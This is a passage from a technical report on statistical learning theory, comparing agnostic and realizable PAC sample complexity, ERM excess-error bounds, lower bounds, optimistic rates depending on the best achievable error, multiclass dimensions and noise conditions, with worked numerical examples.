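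true error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + t ≤ training error of h* + t ≤ true error of h* + 2t.

The middle step holds because ERM picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error, and the other two steps follow from uniform convergence. The excess error is therefore at most 2t, or about 5.9% in the example. Solving 2t = ε for n gives the sample size 2·ln(2N/δ)/ε² in the report's first table.

The factor of 2 covers the case in which training error understates the true error of a poor classifier and overstates that of the best one. Suppose h* has a true error of 10% and a training error of 12.96%, while a rival has a true error of 15.9% and a training error of 12.94%. Both deviations are within the limit, and ERM chooses the rival because its training error is lower. The bound for a perfect fit on the same sample was 0.17%, about 35 times smaller than the 5.9% bound here. With a million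 examples, the two bounds are 0.0017% and 0.59%, a ratio of about 350.

The bound from this proof could be loose. Hoeffding's inequality allows the same deviation for every classifier, although the training error of a nearly perfect classifier varies much less than that of one that is wrong half the time. The proof also bounds the deviations of ĥ and h* separately, although both are evaluated on the same examples. Comparing the two classifiers directly avoids both problems, but the worst-case rate is still 1/√n.

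### A vote between two classifiers

Suppose classifiers g and h disagree only on a region of probability ρ. Outside it they make the same mistakes, which cancel when we compare their training errors. Inside it, each example's label matches exactly one of the two. A learner that chooses between g and h by training error therefore picks the one that matches more labels in the region.

If g is always right, one sample point where g and h disagree is enough to eliminate h. As in the realizable lower bound, the learner can go wrong only if the sample misses the region where they disagree, which is likely only when that region has probability around 1/n or less.

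With noisy labels, suppose each vote goes to g with probability (1 + β)/2 and to h with probability (1 − β)/2, where the *bias* β is between 0 and 1. The true error of h then exceeds that of g by ρβ. Each example adds 1 to g's lead, subtracts 1, or leaves it unchanged if it falls outside the region. After n examples the expected lead is nρβ. The standard deviation is about √(nρ), because each example contributes a variance of about ρ, the probability that it votes. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) uses the same fact, that the mean squared difference between two classifiers' errors on a random example equals the probability that they disagree.

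The vote is unreliable when the expected lead is smaller than the standard deviation, which happens when nρβ² is less than about 1. The bias β can then be as large as 1/√(nρ), so the excess error that we cannot detect from the sample, ρβ, can be as large as √(ρ/n).

For example, let n = 10,000, ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.02, so that g is right on 51% of examples in the region and h on the other 49%. About 2,000 examples fall in the region. On average, g is right on 40 more of them than h, but the standard deviation of this difference is about 45, so h has the lower training error in nearly one sample in five. Choosing h raises the true error by 0.4 percentage points. Reducing the chance of a wrong choice to 5% would take about 34,000 examples. If g were always right, a single example in the region would rule out h, and 14 examples overall would leave less than a 5% chance that none fell there.

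The next table shows how much excess error a sample of 10,000 can leave undetected, depending on the size of the region.

| Probability of the region (ρ) | Expected votes | Largest bias the vote can miss | Undetected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.45% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If g is always right, the bias is 1 on every region where the two classifiers disagree, so only the row with ρ = 1/n applies and the undetected error is 1/n. In the agnostic setting, the bias may be small on a large region, and the undetected error can reach 1/√n. This can happen even if the labels aren't random. If the correct label is a fixed function of x that agrees with g on 51% of the region and with h on the other 49%, the random choice of x splits the votes the same way.

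The dependence on ρ also explains why ERM's worst-case agnostic rate is √(d/n), without the factor ln(n/d). Applying the union bound to every labeling of the two samples, as in the proof for a perfect fit, bounds the deviation by a term of order √(d·ln(n/d)/n). But that treats nearly identical classifiers as if their deviations were unrelated. *Chaining* instead compares classifiers in stages, on finer and finer scales ρ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. At scale ρ, about (c/ρ)^d representative classifiers, for some constant c, are enough for every member of H to be within distance ρ of one of them. Moving from a representative at one scale to a nearby one at the next changes the deviation by at most about √(ρ·d·ln(c/ρ)/n), because the two disagree on a region of probability about ρ. These changes shrink quickly as ρ falls, so they add up to at most a constant times √(d/n).

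### The coin-tossing lower bound

To show that no learner beats this rate, we start with a guessing game. A coin lands heads with probability either (1 + β)/2 or (1 − β)/2, and a player must guess which after seeing n tosses. Brody and Verbin explain in *The Coin Problem, and Pseudorandomness for Branching Programs* that the player's best strategy is to name the side that came up more often. Being right two times in three takes on the order of 1/β² tosses. To be right 95% of the time, the player needs about 65 tosses if the two probabilities are 60% and 40%, and about 6,800 if they are 51% and 49%.

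Two coins are much easier to tell apart if one of them never lands heads. If the other lands heads 2% of the time, the difference is again two percentage points, but 149 tosses are enough for 95% confidence, because a single head rules out the first coin. Brody and Verbin make an exception for such cases, in which a player only has to check whether any head appeared. Realizability puts the best classifier's error rate at zero, where a small difference is easy to detect. Without realizability, the competing error rates may both be close to one half.

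The majority is the best guess because any particular sequence of tosses is more probable under the coin that favors its more frequent side. Zhang (2019), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, uses *Le Cam's method* to prove a lower bound on the error of every possible strategy. The bound uses the smaller of each sequence's probabilities under the two coins, summed over all sequences. Under at least one of the coins, any strategy has a probability of at least half this sum of being wrong. The sum measures how much the distributions of the two coins' results overlap, and it stays large until n reaches the order of 1/β².

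A learning problem with only one case x is the same game. The source always produces x and tosses the coin to choose its label, and H contains one classifier for each label. Choosing the wrong classifier gives an excess error of β. Zhang shows that with at most ln(1/(16δ))/(8ε²) examples, every learner has an excess error above ε with probability greater than δ on at least one of two such sources. With ε = δ = 0.01, this limit is about 2,290 examples. This bound accounts for the term ln(1/δ)/ε² in the agnostic sample size.

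To bring in the VC dimension, we take d points that H shatters and draw examples uniformly from them. Each point has its own coin, which favors a positive or a negative label independently of the others. Tosses of one coin give no information about the others, so the learner has only about n/d tosses to determine each coin's direction. If β is of order √(d/n), the learner guesses a constant fraction of the directions wrong. The best classifier in H gets every direction right because H contains every labeling of these points, so each wrong guess adds β/d to the learner's excess error. The total excess error is therefore on the order of √(d/n).

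*Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) calculates how large this loss can be. With a stronger bias, each wrong guess adds more error but wrong guesses are rarer, and the expected loss is greatest when β is about 0.75·√(d/n). The average excess error is then about 0.17·√(d/n) when n is large compared with d. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, each coin lands on its favored side 51.2% of the time and gets about 1,000 tosses. The expected lead is 24 votes and the standard deviation is 32, so the majority is wrong about 23% of the time and the average excess error is 0.54%. ERM is nearly the best possible learner on these sources because it takes a majority vote at each point, and it differs from the best learner only in how it breaks ties. The paper also shows that the older lower bound of √(d/(320n)) on the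 excess error holds with probability 0.238, up from 1/64.

In the realizable lower bound, the learner failed because it had never seen some of the rare points. Here it has seen every point about 1,000 times and still gets two or three of the ten wrong. An improper learner does no better, because every labeling of the d points agrees with some classifier in H. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a lower bound of order √(d/n) that holds even for improper and randomized learners whenever L* stays away from zero. A better algorithm or a tighter proof therefore cannot remove the difference between the two rates.

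The hard source depends on the learner and on n. Zhang points out that no single source is hard for every learner, because one learner ignores the data and always outputs that source's best classifier. The source that is hard at n = 10,000 is easy at n = 1,000,000, because each coin then gets 100,000 tosses and the expected lead is more than seven standard deviations.

### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

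The classical proof that the same classes are learnable in the realizable and agnostic settings uses uniform convergence. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that directly converts any realizable learner into an agnostic one.

1. Draw a sample of cases without labels, and a separate sample with labels.
2. For every way in which some classifier in H could label the unlabeled cases, run A on the cases with those labels. This produces a finite list of candidates.
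3. Output the candidate with the lowest training error on the labeled sample.

One of the labelings in step 2 matches the best classifier h*. On that labeling the problem is realizable, so with high probability A returns a candidate that disagrees with h* on a region of probability at most ε/2. We don't know which candidate this is, but its true error is at most L* + ε/2. If the labeled sample estimates every candidate's error to within ε/4, the candidate chosen in step 3 has true error at most L* + ε.

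The unlabeled sample has to be only as large as A needs in the realizable setting, which is of order 1/ε up to logarithmic factors. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of candidates is polynomial in the size of that sample, so the union bound in step 3 adds only a logarithm. But the error rates estimated in step 3 may be far from zero, and estimating them takes on the order of 1/ε² labeled examples.

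For thresholds on a line, the labeled sample grows much faster than the unlabeled sample as ε shrinks. Let δ = 0.05, divided equally between the two stages. For ε = 0.1, the direct argument for thresholds requires 88 unlabeled points, which give 89 labelings. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 7,100 labeled examples to choose among the 89 candidates. For ε = 0.01, the figures are 877 unlabeled points and about 893,000 labeled examples. Reducing ε by a factor of ten thus takes about ten times as many unlabeled points and 126 times as many labeled examples.

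Hopkins and colleagues also describe a problem, due to Benedek and Itai, in which the difference is as large as it can be. The learner knows that the source draws cases uniformly between 0 and 1. H contains the classifier that labels everything positive and, for every finite set of points, the classifier that labels only those points positive. In the realizable setting, one example is enough. If its label is positive, the learner labels everything positive, and otherwise it labels everything negative. Either answer is right with probability one, since a finite set of points has probability zero. The VC dimension is infinite, and the class is learnable only because the learner knows how the source draws its cases.

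Uniform convergence fails for this class at every sample size. If every label is positive, ERM may return the classifier that labels only the sample's own points positive, which fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on almost every new case. The reduction still works. A single unlabeled point has two possible labelings, from which the one-example learner produces the all-positive and all-negative classifiers. If each label is instead decided by a biased coin toss, regardless of x, choosing between these two classifiers is exactly the coin game. The class therefore takes one example to learn in the realizable setting but on the order of 1/ε² in the agnostic one.

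The sample size splits in the same way for private learners, whose output can depend only slightly on any one person's record. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) applies a realizable-to-agnostic reduction to them. The resulting agnostic learner's sample size is that of the realizable private learner, plus a term of order 1/ε that depends on the level of privacy, plus (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The last term contains no privacy parameter and remains even if the realizable learner needs very few examples.

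The reduction saves examples but not computing time. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) notes that running the learner on every possible labeling already takes exponential time. Hopkins and colleagues point out that no efficient general reduction of this kind can exist unless P = NP, because half-spaces are easy to learn in the realizable setting but NP-hard to learn in the agnostic one. Balcan and Haghtalab cite a stronger result by Guruswami and Raghavendra, that finding a half-space with error below one half by any fixed margin is NP-hard even if some half-space is almost perfect.

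## Rates between the two, as a function of the best achievable error

The agnostic bound does not depend on L*. For a class of VC dimension d, it allows an excess error of order √(d/n) whether the best classifier is wrong a third of the time or once in a trillion cases. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, make this comparison and point out that no sample of practical size could distinguish the second problem from a realizable one, for which the rate is d/n. A bound that uses L* gives an excess error of order

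√(L*·d/n) + d/n.

When L* = 0, only the d/n term remains. When L* is a constant such as 1/3, the first term is of order √(d/n) and dominates for large n. The same formula therefore gives both the fast and slow rates. ERM matches it up to a logarithmic factor, and a learner known since August 2026 matches it up to a constant factor at every value of L*.

### Rare errors vary less

If a fixed classifier has true error p, its number of mistakes on n examples has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The standard deviation of its training error is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), which is close to √(p/n) when p is small. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.5% for a classifier that is wrong half the time, 0.3% at p = 10%, 0.1% at p = 1% and 0.01% at p = 0.01%. In the last case, the number of mistakes has a mean of one and a standard deviation of about one, so the standard deviation of the training error is about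 1/n.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same deviation bound for every error rate p. This bound is close to tight if the good classifiers in H are wrong 40% of the time, but loose if they are wrong 1% of the time.

The voting argument in the previous section gives the same result. Two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so if both have true errors near L*, they disagree with probability at most about 2L*. The excess error that can go undetected in a sample of size n is then of order √(L*/n).

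### The formula for a finite class

The *multiplicative Chernoff bound* replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that depends on p:

P(training error ≤ p − t) ≤ e^(−nt²/(2p)).

The exponent equals Hoeffding's, −2nt², at p = 1/4. At p = 1% it is 25 times larger.

For a class of N classifiers, we give each classifier its own t, chosen so that the bound equals δ/N. With a = ln(N/δ)/n, this is t = √(2pa). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

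L ≤ L̂ + √(2La),

where L is its true error and L̂ its training error. The unknown L appears on both sides, but the inequality is quadratic in √L. Solving it gives

√L ≤ (√(2a) + √(2a + 4L̂))/2.

Squaring both sides gives L ≤ L̂ + a + √(a² + 2aL̂). Since the last square root is at most a + √(2aL̂),

L ≤ L̂ + √(2L̂a) + 2a.

In the running example, with a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a is 0.00168. The next table compares the resulting limits on the true error with those from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, which adds 2.9 percentage points to every training error.

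| Training error | Limit from the Chernoff bound | Limit from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 32.9% |

Hoeffding's inequality gives the better limit when the training error is above about 20%, because this form of the Chernoff bound overstates the variance there. In the first row, the limit is twice the 0.17% we found earlier for a perfect fit, because the Chernoff bound gives e^(−np/2) for the probability of a perfect score, while the direct calculation gives e^(−np).

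To bound the excess error of ERM, we again compare the classifier it returns with the best one, h*, whose training error is at least as high. Since h* does not depend on the sample, its training error exceeds L* by at most order √(L*·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/n, which does not depend on N. Substituting this bound on the training error for L̂ gives an excess error of order at most √(L*·a) + a. In the running example, with δ divided equally between the two steps, the excess error is at most 0.35% for L* = 0, 1.3% for L* = 1% and 3.2% for L* = 10%. The Hoeffding argument gave a bound of 5.9% in all three cases.

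### Where the slow term takes over

The terms √(L*·d/n) and d/n are equal when L* = d/n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000 examples, this happens at L* = 0.1%, where the best classifier makes ten mistakes on the training set on average.

For a given source, L* stays fixed as n grows. If L* > 0, the excess error falls roughly like 1/n until n reaches d/L*, and like 1/√n after that. The next table shows this for d = 10 and L* = 1%, which puts the crossover at 1,000 examples. The constants are set to 1, so only the trend matters.

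| Examples | d/n | √(L*·d/n) | Sum | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.2% | 13.2% | |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 6.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 4.8 times |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 3.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.032% | 0.033% | 3.4 times |

As the sample grows, the improvement from ten times as much data approaches a factor of √10, about 3.2. If the best classifier errs once in a trillion cases, the crossover comes at 10¹² examples per unit of VC dimension. Li and colleagues note that until then the slow term at most doubles the realizable rate.

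We can adapt the coin-tossing lower bound to show that the slow term is unavoidable. We put 98% of the probability on a single point that every classifier in H labels correctly, and divide the other 2% among ten shattered points whose labels come from slightly biased coins. With 10,000 examples, about 200 fall on the ten points, or about 20 tosses per coin. The hardest bias for the learner is about 0.17, so L* is about 0.8%. The best possible learner has an average excess error of about 3.8% on the ten points, and 0.08% overall.

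In general, if the coins have total probability 2L*, they receive about 2L*·n examples. The excess error on them is of order √(d/(L*·n)), and multiplying by their probability gives √(L*·d/n). When L* falls below about d/n, each coin gets less than about one toss on average, and the d/n lower bound from rare points is the larger one.

### Infinite classes

Vapnik extended the finite-class inequality to VC classes with what are now called *relative deviation bounds*. They bound the difference between true and training error divided by the square root of the true error. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, give full proofs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

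L ≤ L̂ + 2√(L̂·b) + 4b, where b = (ln M + ln(4/δ))/n

and M is the largest number of labelings that the class produces on 2n points. The step from relative deviations to this inequality is the same quadratic as before.

The proof uses a second sample and random swaps, as in the proof for a perfect fit. If a classifier makes k mistakes on the 2n points, the swaps give the difference between the two halves' mistake counts a standard deviation of at most √k. After division by √k, this difference has the same tail bound for every classifier, whatever its error rate. A single union bound over the M labelings then covers the class.

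One step uses the fact that if a coin's expected number of heads in n tosses is greater than one, the actual number is at least the expected number with probability greater than 1/4. Several publications used this fact without proof before Greenberg and Mohri proved it in 2013.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, b is at most 0.0090. The upper bound on the true error is then 3.6% for a training error of 0, 6.5% for 1% and 19.6% for 10%.

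We can also get a term of order 1/n at any training error if we accept a multiple of the training error in place of the training error itself. For any v > 0, √(2L̂a) is at most vL̂ + a/(2v), so the finite-class inequality gives

L ≤ (1 + v)·L̂ + (2 + 1/(2v))·a.

Cortes and colleagues give the version for VC classes, due to Anthony and Bartlett, in which the last term is 4b(1 + v)/v. They call it remarkable that multiplying the training error by a fixed factor is enough to get a fast rate. But that factor matters unless the training error is close to zero. With v = 0.1 and a training error of 10%, the finite-class limit at 10,000 examples is 12.2%, the same as in the table above. At a million examples it is 11.01%, while the square-root version gives 10.2%. The finite-class limit approaches 11% quickly but never goes below it.

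### Smooth losses

The same pattern appears when a learner predicts numbers and pays a loss that depends on how far off it is. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, proved that ERM has an excess loss of order

H·R² + √(H·L*)·R,

up to logarithmic factors. Here L* is the lowest expected loss in the class, and H bounds the second derivative of the loss function. R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its members can match random plus and minus signs on n points. It is typically of order 1/√n, so the two terms are of order 1/n and √(L*/n). They called this an "optimistic rate", a term they borrowed from Dmitry Panchenko's lecture notes.

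In this setting, smoothness takes the place of the small variance of rare errors. A nonnegative function with a bounded second derivative must be nearly flat wherever its value is near zero, so small changes in a good prediction hardly change the loss. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, lacks this property because it has a kink. For large classes with a kinked loss, the excess loss may fall no faster than 1/√n even when some predictor separates the labels perfectly.

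Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, put the factor hidden in this result at 200,000·(ln n)³. For linear regression with Gaussian data they reduced it to 1, so the expected loss is at most (√L̂ + R)², apart from lower-order terms, where L̂ is the training loss. Expanding the square gives L̂ + 2√L̂·R + R², which has the same three parts as the bound for classifiers.

### What ERM loses

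ERM has the best possible worst-case rate in the agnostic setting but can lose a factor of ln(n/d) in the realizable one, even though the realizable problem is easier. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, explain that the hardest distributions determine the agnostic guarantee, so ERM can achieve it and still use more examples than necessary on easier distributions. This inefficiency becomes visible when we evaluate ERM separately at each value of L*.

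Hanneke and colleagues did this in 2024. They showed that the excess error of ERM is at most of order

√(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n) + d·ln(n/d)/n,

leaving out the δ terms. Compared with the target formula, the first term is larger by a factor of √ln(1/L*), which is about 1.5 at L* = 10%, 2.1 at 1% and 2.6 at 0.1%. They also proved that every proper learner pays this factor on some classes and sources, as long as L* is below some constant and above a multiple of d·ln(n/d)/n.

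Their example uses u points, with u about d/L*. Every true label is positive, but each classifier in H labels exactly d points negative. The distribution makes d of the points slightly rarer than the others, so the best classifier labels those d points negative. A proper learner has to find them by counting how often each point appears in the sample.

Suppose d = 10, u = 1,000 and n = 100,000. An ordinary point appears about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 10. Each of the ten rare points has 77 expected appearances, so L* = 0.77%. About ten of the 990 ordinary points will appear 77 times or fewer by chance. The learner's best strategy is to choose the ten points it has seen least often. Several of those will be ordinary points, and each wrong choice adds 0.023 percentage points to its error. The factor √ln(1/L*) arises because the d lowest counts among u points lie on the order of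 √ln(u/d) standard deviations below the mean, and u/d is about 1/L*. An improper learner can avoid this problem by labeling everything positive, which is always correct but isn't allowed in H.

### Learners that reach the formula

Hanneke and colleagues remove the factor by training pairs of classifiers that disagree. The classifiers that ERM might plausibly return all have true errors close to L*. If every two of them disagree on a region of probability less than about L*/ln(1/L*), their training errors rise and fall together, and plain ERM already achieves √(L*·d/n).

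Otherwise some pair disagrees on a larger region. Exactly one of the two is wrong at each point there, so a substantial part of their errors falls in that region. For example, if both have a true error of 4% and they disagree on 2% of cases, each is wrong on about half of that region, or 1% of all cases. On the remaining 98%, they make identical mistakes, which are 3% of all cases. Restricting the problem to cases where the pair agrees therefore lowers the best error from 4% to about 3%.

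The algorithm repeats this step on the cases where all the pairs so far agree, until the best error there has fallen to about L*/ln(1/L*), where ERM's extra logarithm cancels. The cases on which some pair disagrees have a total probability of about L*, so about L*·n training examples fall there. ERM on those examples alone has an excess error of order √(d/(L*·n)) within the region, which adds about √(L*·d/n) to the overall error. To classify a new case, the algorithm checks whether any pair disagrees on it and uses the ERM classifier for that region.

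Because the data is divided among the rounds, the d/n term in their bound has an extra factor of (ln(n/d))⁵, which is about 15,700 at n/d = 1,000. The square-root term is larger than the d/n term only if L* is greater than (ln(n/d))¹⁰·d/n. Even ignoring the hidden constants, no error rate below 1 satisfies this until n/d passes 10¹⁵, so the improvement over ERM is an asymptotic result.

Asilis and colleagues studied the case where L* is small. Their learner has a true error of at most 2.1·L* plus terms of order √(L*·d/n) + d/n. If L* is at most a constant times d/n, the extra 1.1·L* is also of order d/n, so the learner is optimal in that range. It adapts the recursive splitting from Hanneke's realizable learner, runs ERM on a random selection of the resulting subsamples and takes a majority vote. A simple version has a factor of 15 in front of L*. To reduce the factor to 2.1, the algorithm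 trains two such votes independently, then trains an ERM classifier on examples from a region where the votes disagree. It follows the votes when they agree by a clear margin and the ERM classifier otherwise. It needs only an ERM routine, so it is computationally practical whenever ERM is. But when L* is 10%, the bound on its true error is above 21%.

Mathiasen and colleagues settled the remaining range of L* with a learner whose excess error matches the lower bound at every L*, up to a constant. The learner doesn't need to know L* or δ. They start with a *leave-one-out* problem, in which the learner is given n cases and all but one of their labels and must predict the missing label.

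Every possible labeling of the n cases is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins two labelings that differ on one case. A learner that is missing one label can identify the edge but not which end is the true labeling. A prediction rule is therefore a choice of arrow on every edge, pointing to the predicted labeling. For thresholds on three points, suppose the learner sees positive labels on the left and right points but not the middle label. The edge joins (+, −, +) and (+, +, +), and an arrow toward (+, +, +) predicts a positive label, which is wrong if the truth is (+, −, +). If we leave out each case in turn, the number of mistakes equals the number of arrows that point away from the true labeling.

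In the realizable setting, the true labeling is one that H can produce. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that we can draw the arrows so that at most d of them leave any such corner. In the agnostic setting, any corner may be the truth. Let k be the number of mistakes that the best classifier in H makes on a labeling, which is its distance from the nearest labeling that H can produce. Mathiasen and colleagues proved that there is one way to draw the arrows such that at most

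k + 120√(dk) + 7202·d

of them leave each corner. Dividing by n gives the target formula, with k/n in place of L*.

The proof first divides each edge fractionally between its two ends. It picks a random half of the cases, finds the labeling in H that best fits the labels on that half, and uses that labeling to predict a case outside the half. The prediction doesn't depend on the hidden label, so it is wrong for exactly one end of the edge. Averaging over the random halves gives each end a share of the edge, and the two shares add up to 1. The shares at a corner add up to at most k plus a term of order √(dn), which alone would give only the slow rate. But the same bound holds for any subset of the edges at a corner, with the size of the subset replacing n. This shows that no set of corners contains too many edges, and Hall's theorem, a classical result on matching, then turns the shares into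 arrows.

To get a guarantee that holds for nearly every sample, the learner applies the leave-one-out rule to training sets of increasing size and averages the predictions into a score between −1 and 1. When L* is zero, predicting the sign of this score would at most double the error, which is acceptable, but doubling the error would make the bound too weak when L* is positive. The learner instead chooses the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on the last third of the data.

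The next table compares the learners, leaving out the δ terms and constants other than the multiple of L*.

| Learner | Multiple of L* | Square-root term | 1/n term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | √(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n) | d·ln(n/d)/n |
| Hanneke and colleagues | 1 | √(L*·d/n) | d·(ln(n/d))⁵/n |
| Asilis and colleagues | 2.1 | √(L*·d/n) | d/n |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | 1 | √(L*·d/n) | d/n |

The constant in the last row is 7·10⁸, or 2·10⁸ with a slightly larger δ term. Even with the smaller constant, for d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the excess error falls below 1 only after about 3.4 billion examples if L* = 0, and after about 7·10¹⁶ if L* = 10%. The construction also chooses arrows for a cube with 2ⁿ corners, so implementing it directly is infeasible. The theorem establishes how the achievable error depends on L*, d and n, but the relative deviation bounds give far better numerical limits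 for real classifiers.

### More than two labels

With two labels, the VC dimension governs both terms of the formula. With many labels, the two terms depend on different dimensions.

The *Natarajan dimension* (Nat) is the size of the largest set of points that has two labelings, different at every point, such that H can produce every mixture of the two. The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension* (DS) has a weaker condition. It is the size of the largest set of points on which H produces some finite collection of labelings such that, for each labeling and each point, the collection contains another labeling that differs only at that point. With two labels, both equal the VC dimension.

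DS and Nat differ, for example, for the class of six classifiers that label two points AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA. Each labeling has a neighbor that differs only on the first point and another that differs only on the second, so DS = 2. But no two labels for the first point combine with two labels for the second in all four ways, so Nat = 1. Some larger classes have Nat = 1 and infinite DS, and a class is learnable only if DS is finite.

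This made DS look like the only dimension that mattered, and a natural guess for the agnostic sample size was DS/ε². Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved that it is much smaller. Up to logarithmic factors and the δ term, on the order of

Nat/ε² + DS^1.5/ε

examples are enough. Nat therefore governs the slow term, and DS affects only the fast one. Their algorithm uses separate samples for three steps.

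1. It runs a realizable learner on many small subsamples to build a finite set of candidates. One of these agrees with the best classifier on nearly all the cases that the best classifier gets right.

2. From the candidates it selects a short list, which gives each case a small menu of possible labels. Whenever the best classifier is right, its label is almost always on the menu.

3. It learns to choose among the labels on the menu.

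The first two steps need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, because a failure there means a correct label is missing altogether. The third step chooses between labels that may be almost equally frequent, as in the voting argument, and needs Nat/ε² examples.

Step 2 requires more than a menu that usually contains the true label. Suppose the label is 0 with probability 1/3 and is otherwise drawn uniformly from K other labels, and each classifier in H gives one fixed label to every input. The menu of all K other labels contains the true label two-thirds of the time. The best classifier always answers 0 and is right a third of the time, but a learner restricted to this menu is rarely right if K is large.

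*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) reduced the DS^1.5 in the upper bound to DS, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For a class with Nat = 1 and DS = 1,000, ignoring those factors, an excess error of 1% takes about 100,000 examples for the menu (DS/ε) and 10,000 for the choice (Nat/ε²). The guess of DS/ε² would have given ten million. The two parts are equal at an excess error of 0.1%, and below that the Natarajan term is larger.

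In the realizable case, he proves that 9.64·(DS + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough. The bound also applies to two labels, where DS = d. With d = 10, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it limits the error to about 1.3%, while the limit for an arbitrary consistent classifier is 2.6%.

Li and colleagues extended the multiclass result to include L*, proving that the optimal excess error is of order √(L*·Nat/n) + DS/n at every fixed L*, up to logarithmic factors. They checked the main theorems by computer. The two terms are equal when L* = DS²/(Nat·n). With DS = 100, Nat = 1 and a million examples, they are equal at L* = 1%. For a two-label class with d = 100 and the same sample size, they are equal at 0.01%, so the many-label problem keeps its fast rate up to a best error 100 times higher.

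## Label noise and a wrong hypothesis class: which one slows learning

A problem can fail to be realizable because its labels are noisy or because the hypothesis class is wrong. Either can happen without the other, and they slow learning by different amounts.

The *Bayes classifier* predicts the more probable label at every x, and no function has a lower true error. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, sort the known rates by the amount of noise and by whether H contains the Bayes classifier. If H doesn't contain it, the rate also depends on the *diameter* K of H, the largest number of cases on which two of its members disagree. The table gives worst-case excess errors without logarithmic factors. The middle entry in its first row comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*.

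| Labels | H contains the Bayes classifier | H misses it, diameter K | H misses it, infinite diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | d/n | K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/n | 1/√n |
| Bounded noise with margin γ | d/(γn) | K/(γn) | 1/√n |
| Arbitrary noise | √(d/n) | √(d/n) | √(d/n) |

The upper left entry is the realizable setting. Noise alone slows learning only if some labels can be arbitrarily close to coin flips, and a wrong class alone does so only if it contains two hypotheses that disagree on infinitely many inputs. Most classes in use, including thresholds and half-spaces, contain such a pair, so a wrong class is usually the more serious problem.

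### Noise that stays away from one half

Let the more probable label at x have probability (1 + m(x))/2. The *margin* m(x) is 1 if x determines the label and 0 if the label is a fair coin flip. *Massart's condition* requires H to contain the Bayes classifier and m(x) to be at least some γ > 0 at every x. For example, if x determines the label but noise flips it with probability 5%, the more probable label has probability 0.95, so γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, x determines the label and H contains the rule that produces it, so the problem is realizable.

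Comparing two classifiers shows why bounded noise allows a fast rate. Suppose h disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a region of probability ρ, where the margin is m. We cannot reliably tell the two apart from n samples if nρm² is below about 1, that is, if ρ is below about 1/(nm²). The excess error of h is ρm, so the undetected excess error is at most about 1/(nm). Massart's condition requires m ≥ γ for some fixed γ > 0, which makes this at most about 1/(γn). In the agnostic setting, the margin can shrink as the region grows, and the undetected excess error can reach 1/√n.

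In 2006, Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec proved the corresponding result for a class of VC dimension d. ERM has an excess error of at most order d·ln(nγ²/d)/(γn). For d ≥ 2 and γ ≥ √(d/n), every learner has an excess error of at least order d/(γn) on some source. At γ = √(d/n), this lower bound equals √(d/n), the slow rate. The coins in the agnostic lower bound had a bias of this order, and the class contained the best classifier. Their source therefore satisfies Massart's condition, but with a margin that shrinks as n grows. If γ is fixed, the coins can't get fairer as n grows, so the rate becomes fast.

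With d = 10 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is about 3.2%. Ignoring constants, the bounded-noise formula gives a smaller value than this as long as fewer than about 48% of the labels are wrong.

### The Bernstein condition

A more general condition covers the realizable setting, bounded noise and several cases in between. Let h* be the best classifier in H. On a random example, let Z be 1 if f errs and h* doesn't, −1 if h* errs and f doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The mean of Z is the excess error of f, which we call E. The *Bernstein condition* requires constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1 such that, for every f in H,

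mean of Z² ≤ B·E^β.

Here β is an exponent, not the coin bias of earlier sections. The variance of Z is at most the mean of Z², which for classifiers is the probability that f and h* disagree. The condition therefore requires a classifier nearly as good as h* to agree with it on nearly every case.

In the realizable setting, h* never errs, so Z is 1 where f errs and 0 elsewhere. Z and Z² therefore have the same mean, and the condition holds with B = 1 and β = 1. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) extends this to any loss between 0 and C for which the best predictor has zero expected loss, with B = C.

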